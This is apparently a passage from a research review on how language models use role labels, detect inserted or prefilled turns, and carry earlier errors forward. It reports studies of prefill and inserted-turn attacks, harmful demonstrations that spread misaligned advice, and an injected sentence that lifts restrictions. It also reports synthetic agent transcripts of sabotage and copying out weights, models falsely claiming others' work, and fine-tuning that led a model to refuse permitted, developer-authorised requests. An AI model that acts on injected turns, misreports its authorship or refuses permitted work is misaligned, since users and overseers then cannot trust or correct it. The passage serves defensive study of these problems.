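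Han and colleagues' test can't show whether that happened, because each conversation had one question and the model could only pick an option. Suppose a model has accepted that Virginia was the first state and is then asked how to treat a burn. If it gives sound advice, it was only misinformed about Virginia, but if it invents a remedy, it may have picked up a disregard for the truth. Adding such a follow-up question under both labels would make the design a small test of broad spread.

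### Rules about whose instructions count

Developers also train models on roles more directly, but mostly to teach them whose instructions to follow. In 2024, Eric Wallace and others proposed the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles by authority that models are trained to follow. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank tool output. A demonstration, such as the curt answer "Salt. Then wash it.", falls outside this ranking because it doesn't command the model to be curt.

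OpenAI has written similar rules into its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz quotes a rule from the first version, published in 2024, that models should by default treat instructions inside quoted text as information, whichever message contains the quotation. That version gave the platform the most authority, followed by the developer, the user and then tools, and it did not rank the assistant's own earlier messages.

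OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026. It keeps the chain of command, the system of authority levels explained in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The company's reason, given in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so it is unlikely to reverse the earlier position on quoted text.

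The Spec's subsection on context gives user-supplied examples a legitimate influence. Ten curt answers pasted into a message are decent evidence that the user likes curt answers. A model that followed the Spec perfectly could then be curt about basil, and perhaps about a quarrel with a sister, without mistaking the user's text for its own. If the examples were reckless, protection would have to come from OpenAI's rules about harm, not from correct role labels. The October 2025 version of the Spec describes only intended behaviour (OpenAI, 2025), so finding out what models actually do with the labels requires measurement.

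### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues investigated this question with a role probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations at a token to estimate which role the model has assigned to that token.

A probe trained on ordinary conversations could identify the role from the writing alone, since users mostly ask questions and assistants mostly explain things, and never learn what the role label does. To prevent this, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put every passage inside the tags for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning (the working before a reasoning model's answer), assistant and tool. The text of a passage is identical in all five copies, so a probe can only tell them apart by the effect of the tags on the activations.

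For a token with activations h, the probe calculates

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_q exp(w_q · h + b_q)

where r is a role, the sum runs over all the roles q, and the weights w and b come from training on the tagged passages. This gives a probability for each role, which the researchers then average over a stretch of text. They left out the activations at the tags themselves, so the probe measures only how the tags affect the words between them. They also added filler text so that no role always came later in the sequence than the others. Finally, they kept only probes that could identify roles in real conversations, although the probes had never seen a conversation in training.

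### Text that sounds like the assistant

In one experiment, the researchers used a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran it through the model with the correct tags, then with no tags, and then with the whole conversation inside one pair of user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text registered as its original role:

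| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All inside user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Removing the tags or putting the reasoning and answers under the wrong tags made almost no difference. Inside user tags, the assistant's answers registered as user text at only 1%. This layout resembles a transcript pasted into a user's message, so the result is relevant to the savings examples. If pasted answers sound like an assistant, the model may represent them much as it represents its own.

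Ye and colleagues then went from a single conversation with one model to 200 conversations and four open models, and put all the text inside tool tags. The assistant's text still registered as the assistant's at 85 to 98%, compared with 93 to 100% under the correct tags. Users' text was only slightly easier to relabel, and still registered as the user's at 76 to 88%. The pattern held from the models' early layers to their late ones.

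This is probably because style and label almost always agree in training. Text under the assistant label sounds like an assistant, so a model can identify the role from style alone, and ordinary training does little to make it use the label instead.

### Where labels still make a difference

Role labels can strongly affect how a model responds to text. When Han and colleagues moved a passage from the assistant's label to the user's, the tuned Llama-3-8B became far more likely to treat it as true. In the role experiment by Liu and colleagues, Grok 4.1 responded very differently to assistant turns than to tool results. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations, is therefore too strong as a description of how models behave.

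The kind of text may explain part of the disagreement. A paragraph about Jamestown could come from anyone, so the label is the only clue to its author. The probes learned from similarly neutral passages and could tell their roles apart, so models do register labels when the style doesn't indicate the role. Labels matter least for answers in an assistant's voice, which are the examples that the protection argument must account for. Grok is harder to fit into this explanation, since the harmful answers in its tool results were ordinary assistant-style advice. It wasn't among the four models with probes, and it may use labels better than they do.

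Probe readings also have limits as evidence. A linear probe finds one direction in the activations for each role, so it could miss information about the label that a model holds in another form. But the readings predicted whether a model would act on text from the wrong source, so they capture something that affects behaviour. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, well short of the largest models. In the larger test, each model had written the assistant text itself. Savings advice from a person or another model might sound less like the assistant and register less strongly as assistant text.

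Sounding like the assistant is also not enough for text to change the model's other answers. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini documents that must have sounded about as much like an assistant as their demonstrations did, but the documents hardly ever led to misaligned answers. If Gemini confuses roles as the open models do, the confusion had almost no effect on its other answers until something prompted it to continue.

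Ye and colleagues raise a related possibility for future research, that an enthusiastic product page in a tool result might make the model itself more enthusiastic. A harmless trait would then have spread broadly without an assistant label or a cue to continue. The result with Gemini's documents suggests that the effect would be small, but safety training discourages reckless advice, not enthusiasm, so the two traits might spread differently.

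### Shortcuts that pass for role learning

Developers could try to train models to use the labels properly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found that such training can produce excellent test scores without teaching the roles at all. (They are not the group that studied persona features.)

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, then gave it system messages containing a restriction, such as a finance assistant that must not recommend particular investments. In one version of the test, the user's message included a sentence lifting the restriction, and the model should ignore that sentence. In the other, the same sentence was in the system message, where the developer may lift the restriction. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from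 the system message. Afterwards it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The training made the model more cautious but less sensitive to who was speaking, which a test that put the sentence only in user messages would have missed.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to find out what models learn instead of roles. They used about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either an instruction or data. In one, the system message contained an instruction to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user wrote, "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response was "Hypothetical", rather than an answer to the user's question.

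The model seemed to learn this well, but when the researchers swapped the system and user texts, its output hardly changed. It had learned to follow certain kinds of task, whichever role they came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped a good deal, but further tests exposed a second shortcut: the model gave special weight to the words nearest the start of the text. When a general sentence or two came before the real task in the system message, accuracy on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Meaningless filler in the same place also lowered accuracy, as did changing the position numbers, which encode where each token stands, without adding any text.

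Ye and colleagues found much the same thing. Their probes registered text less strongly as system text the further it was from the start, and inserting system tags made no difference.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the tokens' position numbers. If the last token of the system message is numbered k, the first token of the user's message would normally be k + 1. They numbered it k + 1 + d, with d equal to 256 or 512, and kept the order within each message. The gap changes the number of every token in the user's message, whereas a tag adds only a few tokens at its edge. Strengthening the tags had little effect.

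The gap helped on some of the four sets of hostile messages but not all. Llama-3-8B improved most on one set, where it gave the right response 62% of the time, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning. On another set it improved only from 33% to 37%, and on a third it fell from 90% to 85%. Gemma-2-9b improved from 70% to 92% on one set and from 37% to 50% on another, and was already near 100% on the other two. Neither model lost much accuracy on harmless messages.

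These experiments covered only system and user messages. The system message always comes first, so its position can stand in for its role. User and assistant turns alternate, so position hardly helps to tell them apart, and style is the more obvious shortcut. A gap in the position numbers would have to recur at every change of speaker. Wang and colleagues also discuss other researchers' method of adding a role signal to every token, which might suit alternating turns better.

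Developers could also swap texts to train a model to rely on role labels rather than style, by putting assistant-sounding text in user messages and user-sounding text in assistant turns. The resulting model might resist pasted examples much better than current models do, but it would also have learned to treat anything under the assistant label as its own.

### What perfect label reading would leave open

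The protection argument has nothing to say about inserted turns, which a model that read every label correctly would still take for the assistant's. A rough formula shows how protection against one kind of example can weaken protection against the other. Let s again be the probability that the assistant wrote an example, as the model judges it, and suppose that

s = w·L + (1 − w)·V

where L is 1 if the example has the assistant label and 0 if it has the user label, V is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the example sounds like the assistant, and w is the weight that the model puts on the label as opposed to the style. For an example that sounds very like the assistant, with V = 0.9, the formula gives:

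| Weight on the label (w) | s in a user's message | s in an assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Moving an example from the user's message to an assistant turn always raises s by w. Training that increases w makes user-supplied examples weaker evidence about the assistant, and correct attribution limits how much they can ever show. The same training also makes inserted assistant turns more convincing, which does the most harm when they don't sound like the assistant. With V = 0.3, s for an assistant turn is 0.37 when w is 0.1 and 1 when w is 1. A model has some chance of noticing such turns if it goes by style, but not if it goes only by labels.

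If we treat the probe readings as values of s, we can estimate w for the four open models. Wrong tags lowered the reading for assistant text by only 2 to 12 points, so w would be between about 0.02 and 0.12. In that case, moving the savings examples into assistant turns would barely change which author the model attributed them to. Any extra spread from assistant turns would have to come mostly from something else, such as the message boundaries or the cue to continue. But real models surely don't combine the two cues this neatly, and Grok's behaviour suggests a much larger w.

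### A system message that marks the examples as evidence

A developer doesn't have to rely on the labels and can tell the model how to treat the examples. Liu and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user's message contained harmful advice and a request to continue in the same way. Some requests were plain, and others also claimed a special authority. The researchers sent each message twice, once alone and once with a system message that marked the advice as untrusted evidence. Nothing in the user's message changed between the two. As in their role experiment, each rate of misaligned answers below comes from 105 answers:

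| Examples and request | No system message | With the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, plain request | 53.3% | 0% |
| Finance, request claiming authority | 40.0% | 0% |
| Sports, plain request | 49.5% | 0% |
| Sports, request claiming authority | 56.2% | 0% |

With no misaligned answers out of 105, the true rate in each row could still be as high as about 3.5%. A person rated a sample of the answers without knowing which condition they came from, and judged 14 of the 16 answers given without a system message to be misaligned, but none of the 12 given with one. The model judge had rated only four of those 16 as misaligned, so the real drop may be larger than the table shows.

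Gemini was still reading the untrusted text. In a separate check, the researchers hid a code in the text and asked for it. With a system message in place, the model found the code in all 64 cases in every condition.

Marking the advice inside the user's message worked less well. Liu and colleagues tagged it as untrusted data, at first without a system message. The plain request still led to misaligned answers 47.6% of the time in finance and 49.5% in sports. For the request that claimed authority, the rates were 16.2% and 13.3%, well below those without tags. Adding a system message again brought all four rates to zero.

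These results show that Gemini can be given harmful examples, along with a request to continue them, and not adopt the behaviour. They don't show that it separates roles well. The system message identified the kind of source the text came from, but it also gave an instruction that outranked the user's. A model that couldn't distinguish between authors could produce the same zeros by following that instruction. A fairer test of role separation would use a system message that stated who wrote the examples but gave no instruction about how to respond to them.

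The researchers tested only Gemini, using a few fixed prompts. Such a message may have less effect on other models. Han and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On the Google questions, this cut average susceptibility by 69% in GPT-4o and 20% in GPT-4o mini, but made little difference in the four open models.

Liu and colleagues tested only harmful examples placed in a user's message. If the examples were inserted as assistant turns, the system message would have to contradict the template and get the model to treat answers under its own label as someone else's. Such a system message could help a developer who takes over a conversation from another model and doesn't want that model's habits to carry over. It does not protect against a developer who inserts harmful turns on purpose, because that developer also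 writes the system message.

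## Whether a model can tell its own turns from inserted ones

A model could disregard inserted turns, despite their label, if it could tell that somebody else had written them.

### Detection and resistance

Suppose a model consistently prefers a wildflower garden to a manicured lawn, and a developer inserts a past turn in which it chose the lawn. The model detects the insertion if it says that the turn is not its own, and resists it if it goes back to choosing the garden.

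A model can reject an inserted answer without recognizing that it was inserted. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted this answer, which favored the lawn, into a conversation with Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for a final choice. The model switched to the wildflower garden but still treated the inserted answer as its own, explaining, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." A model can also go along with text it recognizes as inserted. If the developer prefills the start of an answer in praise of lawns, the model may finish the praise and then say, when asked, that it didn't write the opening.

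Detecting inserted turns bears on whether a model counts them as its own conduct, but a model can resist their influence on its behavior without detecting them. Sensible advice after a run of reckless inserted turns is therefore weak evidence that the model noticed the insertion, since it may just have a strong preference for giving sensible advice.

### A test with harmless preferences

A model that disowns a harmful answer might be reacting to the harm rather than to who wrote it. Wang and colleagues (not the team that studied role separation) avoided this problem by using 1,527 everyday choices, such as tea or coffee. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions for which the model always made the same choice. That left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test.

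The researchers tampered with the model's output in three ways:

- They started its reasoning with text that leaned towards one option and stopped in mid-sentence.
- They wrote the first 15 to 30 words of its answer.
- They inserted a complete past turn that chose one option, followed by a user message asking for a final answer.

In the main test, each model had written the inserted text itself, under instructions to argue for a given option, so the style was close to its own. GPT-5 judged whether the model's final choice went against the inserted text, which counted as resistance. To measure detection, the researchers then asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier words. It had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. The score was

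balanced accuracy = ½ [P("not me" | inserted text) + P("me" | own text)]

so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% when the altered reasoning opposed its preference. It never disowned its own text, so this score means that it detected about 35% of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of them.

When Opus 4.5 could reason before its verdict, its balanced accuracy rose to 96% on altered reasoning and from near chance to about 70% on past turns. The wording of the question also had a large effect, with lower scores when it didn't mention tampering. The model apparently uses evidence about authorship only when prompted to check.

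The method may also partly explain the result for altered reasoning. Wang and colleagues couldn't write into Claude's hidden reasoning, so they opened a visible thinking block in the answer. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged such cases, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time. The published examples of its untampered answers contain the same kind of block, so the block can't be the only cue. But inserting past turns requires no such workaround, and those turns are closer to the demonstrations that developers use.

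### A past turn against a prefilled answer

The table shows how Opus 4.5 responded to text that opposed its preferences. The first and last rows are approximate because they were calculated from the other rows and the overall rates.

| Response | Altered reasoning | Prefilled answer | Inserted past turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and resisted | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| Detected but complied | 11% | 28% | 4% |
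| Resisted without detecting | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Neither | 40% | 53% | 63% |

In 32 to 40% of trials, depending on the kind of tampering, models either detected the tampering without resisting it or resisted it without detecting it. The correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08 across all eight models, the kinds of tampering and both directions of argument.

Prefilled answers are harder for the model to resist than past turns. Opus 4.5 detected 35% of prefilled answers and 9% of past turns, yet it resisted only about 19% of prefilled answers, compared with 33% of past turns. Another count in the paper puts resistance to prefilled answers at about 11%. Prefilled answers are probably harder to resist because the model has to finish a sentence that already takes a position, whereas after a past turn it gets a new message and can start again. In 53% of the cases where it resisted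 a past turn, it gave its usual answer without comment. When it resisted a prefilled answer, it usually needed a transition such as "actually".

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a request for a final answer can itself prompt the model to reconsider. When the past turn was the model's own unaltered answer, the model changed its choice after the same request only about 1% of the time, but that answer already matched its preference, so a change was unlikely anyway. The inserted past turns were also longer than the prefilled openings.

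Opus 4.5 therefore accepted about 91% of the opposing past turns as its own, at least when it had to answer immediately. This supports the premise that a model treats assistant turns as samples of its own behaviour. However, its next answer did not follow the same turns about a third of the time.

### Style, preference and harmful content

To find out what each ability depends on, the researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its arguments. They also compared text that opposed the tested model's preference with text that agreed with it. The table gives odds ratios, the factors by which each change multiplied the odds of detection or resistance. A value of 1 means no effect.

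| Model | Foreign style, detection | Opposed preference, detection | Foreign style, resistance | Opposed preference, resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

The Claude models detect inserted turns mainly because of a mismatch in style. A mismatch in preference is the main cause of resistance, both in these models and in the other four. A foreign style made no difference to detection in Gemini 3 Flash, and the other four models hardly ever detected anything.

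The large effect of preference on resistance is partly built into the measure. A model can only resist text that matches its preference by abandoning that preference, which it is unlikely to do. A foreign style barely affected resistance, and this result is more informative. If models resisted mainly because they recognised someone else's writing, style should have mattered much more.

Detection is also easy to defeat by imitating the model's style. When the writer of the inserted text had five of the model's real answers to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for prefilled answers and from 9% to zero for past turns. Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of texts rewritten in pirate dialect, but Qwen3-coder flagged almost none of those and only 4% of texts in babyish internet slang.

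*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests why a model can mistake imitations of its writing for its own. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could distinguish its own writing from that of people and other models from a sentence or two, but the paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant character. A model that relies on this recognition will treat any text that is sufficiently in character as its own. In tests with role probes, style also outweighed the role label.

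If reckless savings advice is inserted in an assistant's usual voice, we would expect the model to resist it without detecting the insertion, because the values are wrong but the style is right. Wang and colleagues found this pattern with 331 questions about morality and traits such as power-seeking. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% on everyday choices to 86.8% on these questions, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. In one conversation, Opus 4.5 reversed an inserted verdict that it was immoral to wake a niece for school, and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". When it objected to inserted text, it almost never said the text wasn't its own.

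A similar process could explain why harmful assistant turns spread so little in the experiments on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1. Those models could have mistaken the inserted turns for their own earlier answers and still tended to answer the next question well.

### Noticing without being asked

Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to identify inserted turns, which nobody asks a model to do in an ordinary conversation. They replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations, usually with text from another model, and asked how likely it was that someone had inserted the turn. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a 0.80 probability of rating a randomly chosen replacement as more likely to be inserted than a randomly chosen original. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4.1 Mini scored only 0.34, so it tended to rate the originals as more likely to be inserted.

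The tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so the test measures whether a model can detect a turn that doesn't match its neighbours, not whether it can recognise its own writing. A history made up entirely of inserted demonstrations might be harder to detect, because it contains no genuine turns for comparison.

When the user only asked for more help, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its answers. Africa, Souly and colleagues had earlier found, in *Prefill awareness*, that models detected inserted turns inconsistently and rarely did so unprompted. In one conversation, the researchers inserted a formal list of resources into a casual exchange about local crime. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 85% when asked about the list, but wrote another formal list when asked to continue. The inserted turn may have set the style, though Claude often writes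 lists anyway.

A model can also react to foreign text without reporting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about each next token, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over every possible token v. Each of five chat models was less uncertain when it read its own answers than when it read another model's answers to the same questions. The effect was absent in the smallest models and in a base model. In OLMo-3, an open model with published training stages, the first stage of instruction tuning produced it only in assistant turns. Later stages extended it to text in user turns and text with no template. Inserted turns may therefore leave a model less sure of what comes next, but the researchers didn't test whether this makes a trait less likely to spread.

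Explicit reports seem to work differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food, prefilled an answer about haggis, and then asked the model whether anyone had prefilled its answer. It often noticed the prefill. When they replaced its internal record of the question with the record of a question about haggis, it almost stopped reporting tampering, even if they made the change just before it gave its verdict. The model appears to compare its answer with what it had intended to say, but only when it has to report whether the answer was prefilled. This fits the finding that models rarely mention tampering unprompted.

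### Long histories of an agent's work

Detection of inserted turns looks much better in one test with AI agents. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which agents sabotaged research, copied out a model's weights or opened data without permission. They cut each transcript short, had the tested model continue it, and asked whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing them 88% of the time.

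This figure has no control for false alarms, so a model that disowned all misconduct, including its own, would get the same score. A proper control would need transcripts of serious misconduct that Opus 4.5 had produced itself, and these are hard to obtain. The question also mentioned a prefill attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the transcripts, so both the wording of the question and the style of the transcripts could have helped Opus 4.5 answer correctly.

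As a control, the researchers collected 17,835 transcripts of harmless work, including programming tasks, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, and asked models which ones they had written. With the original wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming but only 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on programming and 74% on chats. A general ability to recognise one's own work should not vary this much between types of task.

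Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and passed the tests, then claimed the work and said, "I remember the whole thinking process". On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 instead tended to disown work, including most of its own successes.

Hidden formatting revealed the author in other cases. The software that stored the conversations had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and the tested models could see these tags even though researchers using the usual viewer couldn't. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as its reason for answering "not me". The tags changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. On programming tasks the rate moved about 8 points the other way, but with only 47 transcripts this could be chance. An experiment on inserted demonstrations could have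 the same problem if its software marks real and inserted turns differently.

### What open models say about prefilled answers

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models 1,085 harmful requests and prefilled the start of each answer so that the model appeared to be complying. After the model finished the answer, a user asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant the answer in 25.3% of cases on average.

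This average is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models claim their natural answers. The table gives both rates for six of the models, over all the requests:

| Model | Natural answers claimed | Prefilled answers claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 28.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.9% | 11.2% |
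| Gemma-3-4B | 56.0% | 61.5% |

Qwen3-4B claimed few of the prefilled answers as its own, but also few of its natural answers, while Qwen3-32B claimed nearly all of both. Only some models, such as Qwen3-14B, claimed their natural answers clearly more often than the prefilled ones, and this difference does not necessarily come from recognising authorship. Many of the natural answers to harmful requests were probably refusals, which a model has good reason to stand by. When the prefill was harmless and unrelated to the request, the Qwen models claimed the resulting answers about as often as their natural ones. This suggests that they disowned the harmful answers because of their content rather than because their openings were prefilled.

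The wording of the question also changed the result. When the user asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three larger Qwen models almost always said no, with or without a prefill. Qwen3-14B could therefore deny both that it had meant an answer and that anyone had interfered. A model that claims a prefilled response as its own isn't plainly wrong, since it wrote everything after the opening. Nguyen and colleagues mainly show that a model's answer to one such question is a poor measure of whether it regards a past turn as its own.

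### Newer models and the assistant label

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested 25 open-weight models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. They put the same neutral description in an assistant, user or system message and asked the model who had written it. The models hadn't generated any of these texts, so every assistant message was an inserted turn.

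Seven models said "you" clearly more often about the assistant message than about the others. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 77% for the assistant message and at most 7% for the other two roles. Here this means relying on the role label, although Li and colleagues call it recognising one's own messages. A model that does well on their test would readily accept a developer's inserted answers as its own. The other 18 models were no better at detecting insertions, because they didn't clearly separate the assistant's messages from anyone else's.

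The label's effect can depend on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's template normally puts an empty reasoning block before an assistant message. With the model's reasoning switched off, leaving out this block reduced the probability of "you" from 79% to 10%. Two developers could therefore insert the same answer in the same role, and the model might label only one as its own output.

The researchers found a distinctive mark on the activations for assistant text in 13 of the models, including all seven that claimed the assistant messages. They edited this mark in six of those seven. Removing it from an assistant message stopped the model from claiming the message, and adding it to a user's message made the model more likely to claim it. The edits also changed how the models played a guessing game in which one message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. Whether the model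 acted as the chooser depended on whether that message carried the mark, even though nobody asked who had written it.

These edits test the effect of authorship more cleanly than moving text between messages, because the words, message boundaries and final question stay the same. Researchers could put reckless savings advice in a model's assistant turns, remove the mark, and ask about loneliness. If harmful answers became less common, the model's treating the advice as its own would have been contributing to the spread. Li and colleagues used only neutral texts and the guessing game, so they didn't test this.

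## How a model's earlier answers and mistakes carry over

Models accept most inserted turns as their own, so it matters how their past answers affect the next one. Carry-over means that a model repeats a behaviour because it already appears in its own earlier turns. For example, if a model keeps a running total of someone's spending and gets several totals wrong, carry-over would make it more likely to get the next total wrong. If those mistakes also made it more likely to get the dose of a medicine wrong, that would be broad spread.

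It is hard to measure how much a model's earlier mistakes affect its next answer, because the model might have got that answer wrong anyway. Researchers can check this by comparing the answer with one the model gives after a correct history. But the same mistakes might also have misled the model if someone else had written them, so researchers also need to test it with those mistakes attributed to another author. Most studies only compare the answer with one given after a correct history or no history.

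### Wrong answers planted in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user named a word and the model added its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first total right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

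The length of the conversation could explain this, so the researchers wrote the earlier assistant answers themselves, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Larger models handled long conversations better, but their size didn't help with this problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect after 100 turns with no mistakes in the history, but they still got worse as the researchers added mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They also read records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48% of the failures looked like the same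 effect.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning never referred back to those answers. For models without reasoning, keeping only the last few turns in the context helped, but telling them to recheck their previous total had mixed results.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models drift towards "a personality that makes errors". If so, a model with a history of bad arithmetic should also make more mistakes in geography, but the researchers asked only for totals. They also compared wrong assistant turns only with correct ones, and not with the same wrong totals supplied by a user, which might have caused just as many errors.

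These models date from 2025, and no known study has repeated the test on the leading models of late 2026. Other experiments on conversation history include some newer models.

### Refusals and false answers

Some behaviours may carry over more than others. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied false answers, refusals and sycophancy, which is going along with whatever the user believes. They had three open models answer a series of questions in one conversation and recorded whether each answer showed the behaviour. Their measure was

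C = P(shows it | showed it last time) + P(doesn't show it | didn't last time)

If the previous answer makes no difference, the two probabilities add up to 1. Anything above 1 suggests carry-over.

The researchers put similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent. But a model that refuses one request for a weapon recipe will probably refuse the next one whatever is in its history. They therefore ran another test on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the question the same and comparing cases where the previous answer had shown the behaviour with cases where it hadn't. The last column gives the sum of the two probabilities from that test.

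| Behaviour and questions | C, average of three models | C, same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that refusal carries over most and false answers least. The same-question test supports the claim about false answers better than the claim about refusal, because refusal's lead mostly disappears. This suggests that much of the lead came from the similarity of the questions, although the last column covers only one model and a selected set of questions.

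Carry-over largely faded when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the subject kept changing. Shuffling separates similar questions, so C should fall even if past answers have no influence. The drop could also mean that a model's habits stay within a subject, which would be evidence against broad spread.

Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave similar results, though the researchers couldn't test refusal on them because the providers filter such requests. For false answers, C was between 1.02 and 1.14 in both models. For sycophancy, C was 1.23 in GPT-5 and 1.40 in Opus 4.5 when the user was right, but close to 1 in both when the user was wrong. All the answers were the model's own, so this experiment doesn't compare answers by different authors either.

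### Removing the model's replies

Researchers can also remove the model's replies from the history, rather than add mistakes to it, and see whether the model does better. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) used 48 mathematical word problems and revealed each one a piece at a time over several user messages. The model saw either the whole conversation, including its own replies, or only the user's messages.

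Keeping a model's earlier replies in its history lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the final answer from 0.896 to 0.688, and Mistral-7B's from 0.354 to 0.063. Llama-4 Scout fell from 0.958 to 0.854, but this could be chance. Mistral-7B's failures looked very much like carry-over. In the early turns, it rightly replied that it needed more information. When those replies stayed in its history, it tended to repeat them at the end, even though it then had everything it needed.

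Şenol points out that removing the replies also shortens the context and moves the remaining messages, so the content of the replies may not explain the whole difference. An experiment with 100-turn conversations has the same problem. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within the first twenty turns, even though the questions didn't get harder. Replacing the history with a short summary kept accuracy more than 0.5 higher, but the summary contained the correct state of the task, so the model no longer had to work it out.

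Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether replacing a model's earlier replies improves its answers only because the context gets shorter. (They are not the team that tested whether models recognise their own messages.) They took finished conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. In a subset of 264 conversations, they also repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The average score rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 with the long one, so the shorter context didn't cause the improvement.

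Across all 2,973 conversations, the gain was only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but results varied widely. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the deleted replies contained code that the model needed. DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse without its replies. On tasks graded pass or fail, deleting the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. Deleting a model's earlier replies can therefore remove useful work along with mistakes.

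Li and colleagues edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, to find out which replies mattered. At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, but the researchers tried about six edits in each, and editing made no difference at 57.6% of the positions. Some of the improved conversations might have gone better on a second attempt without any edit. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most effective edits twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

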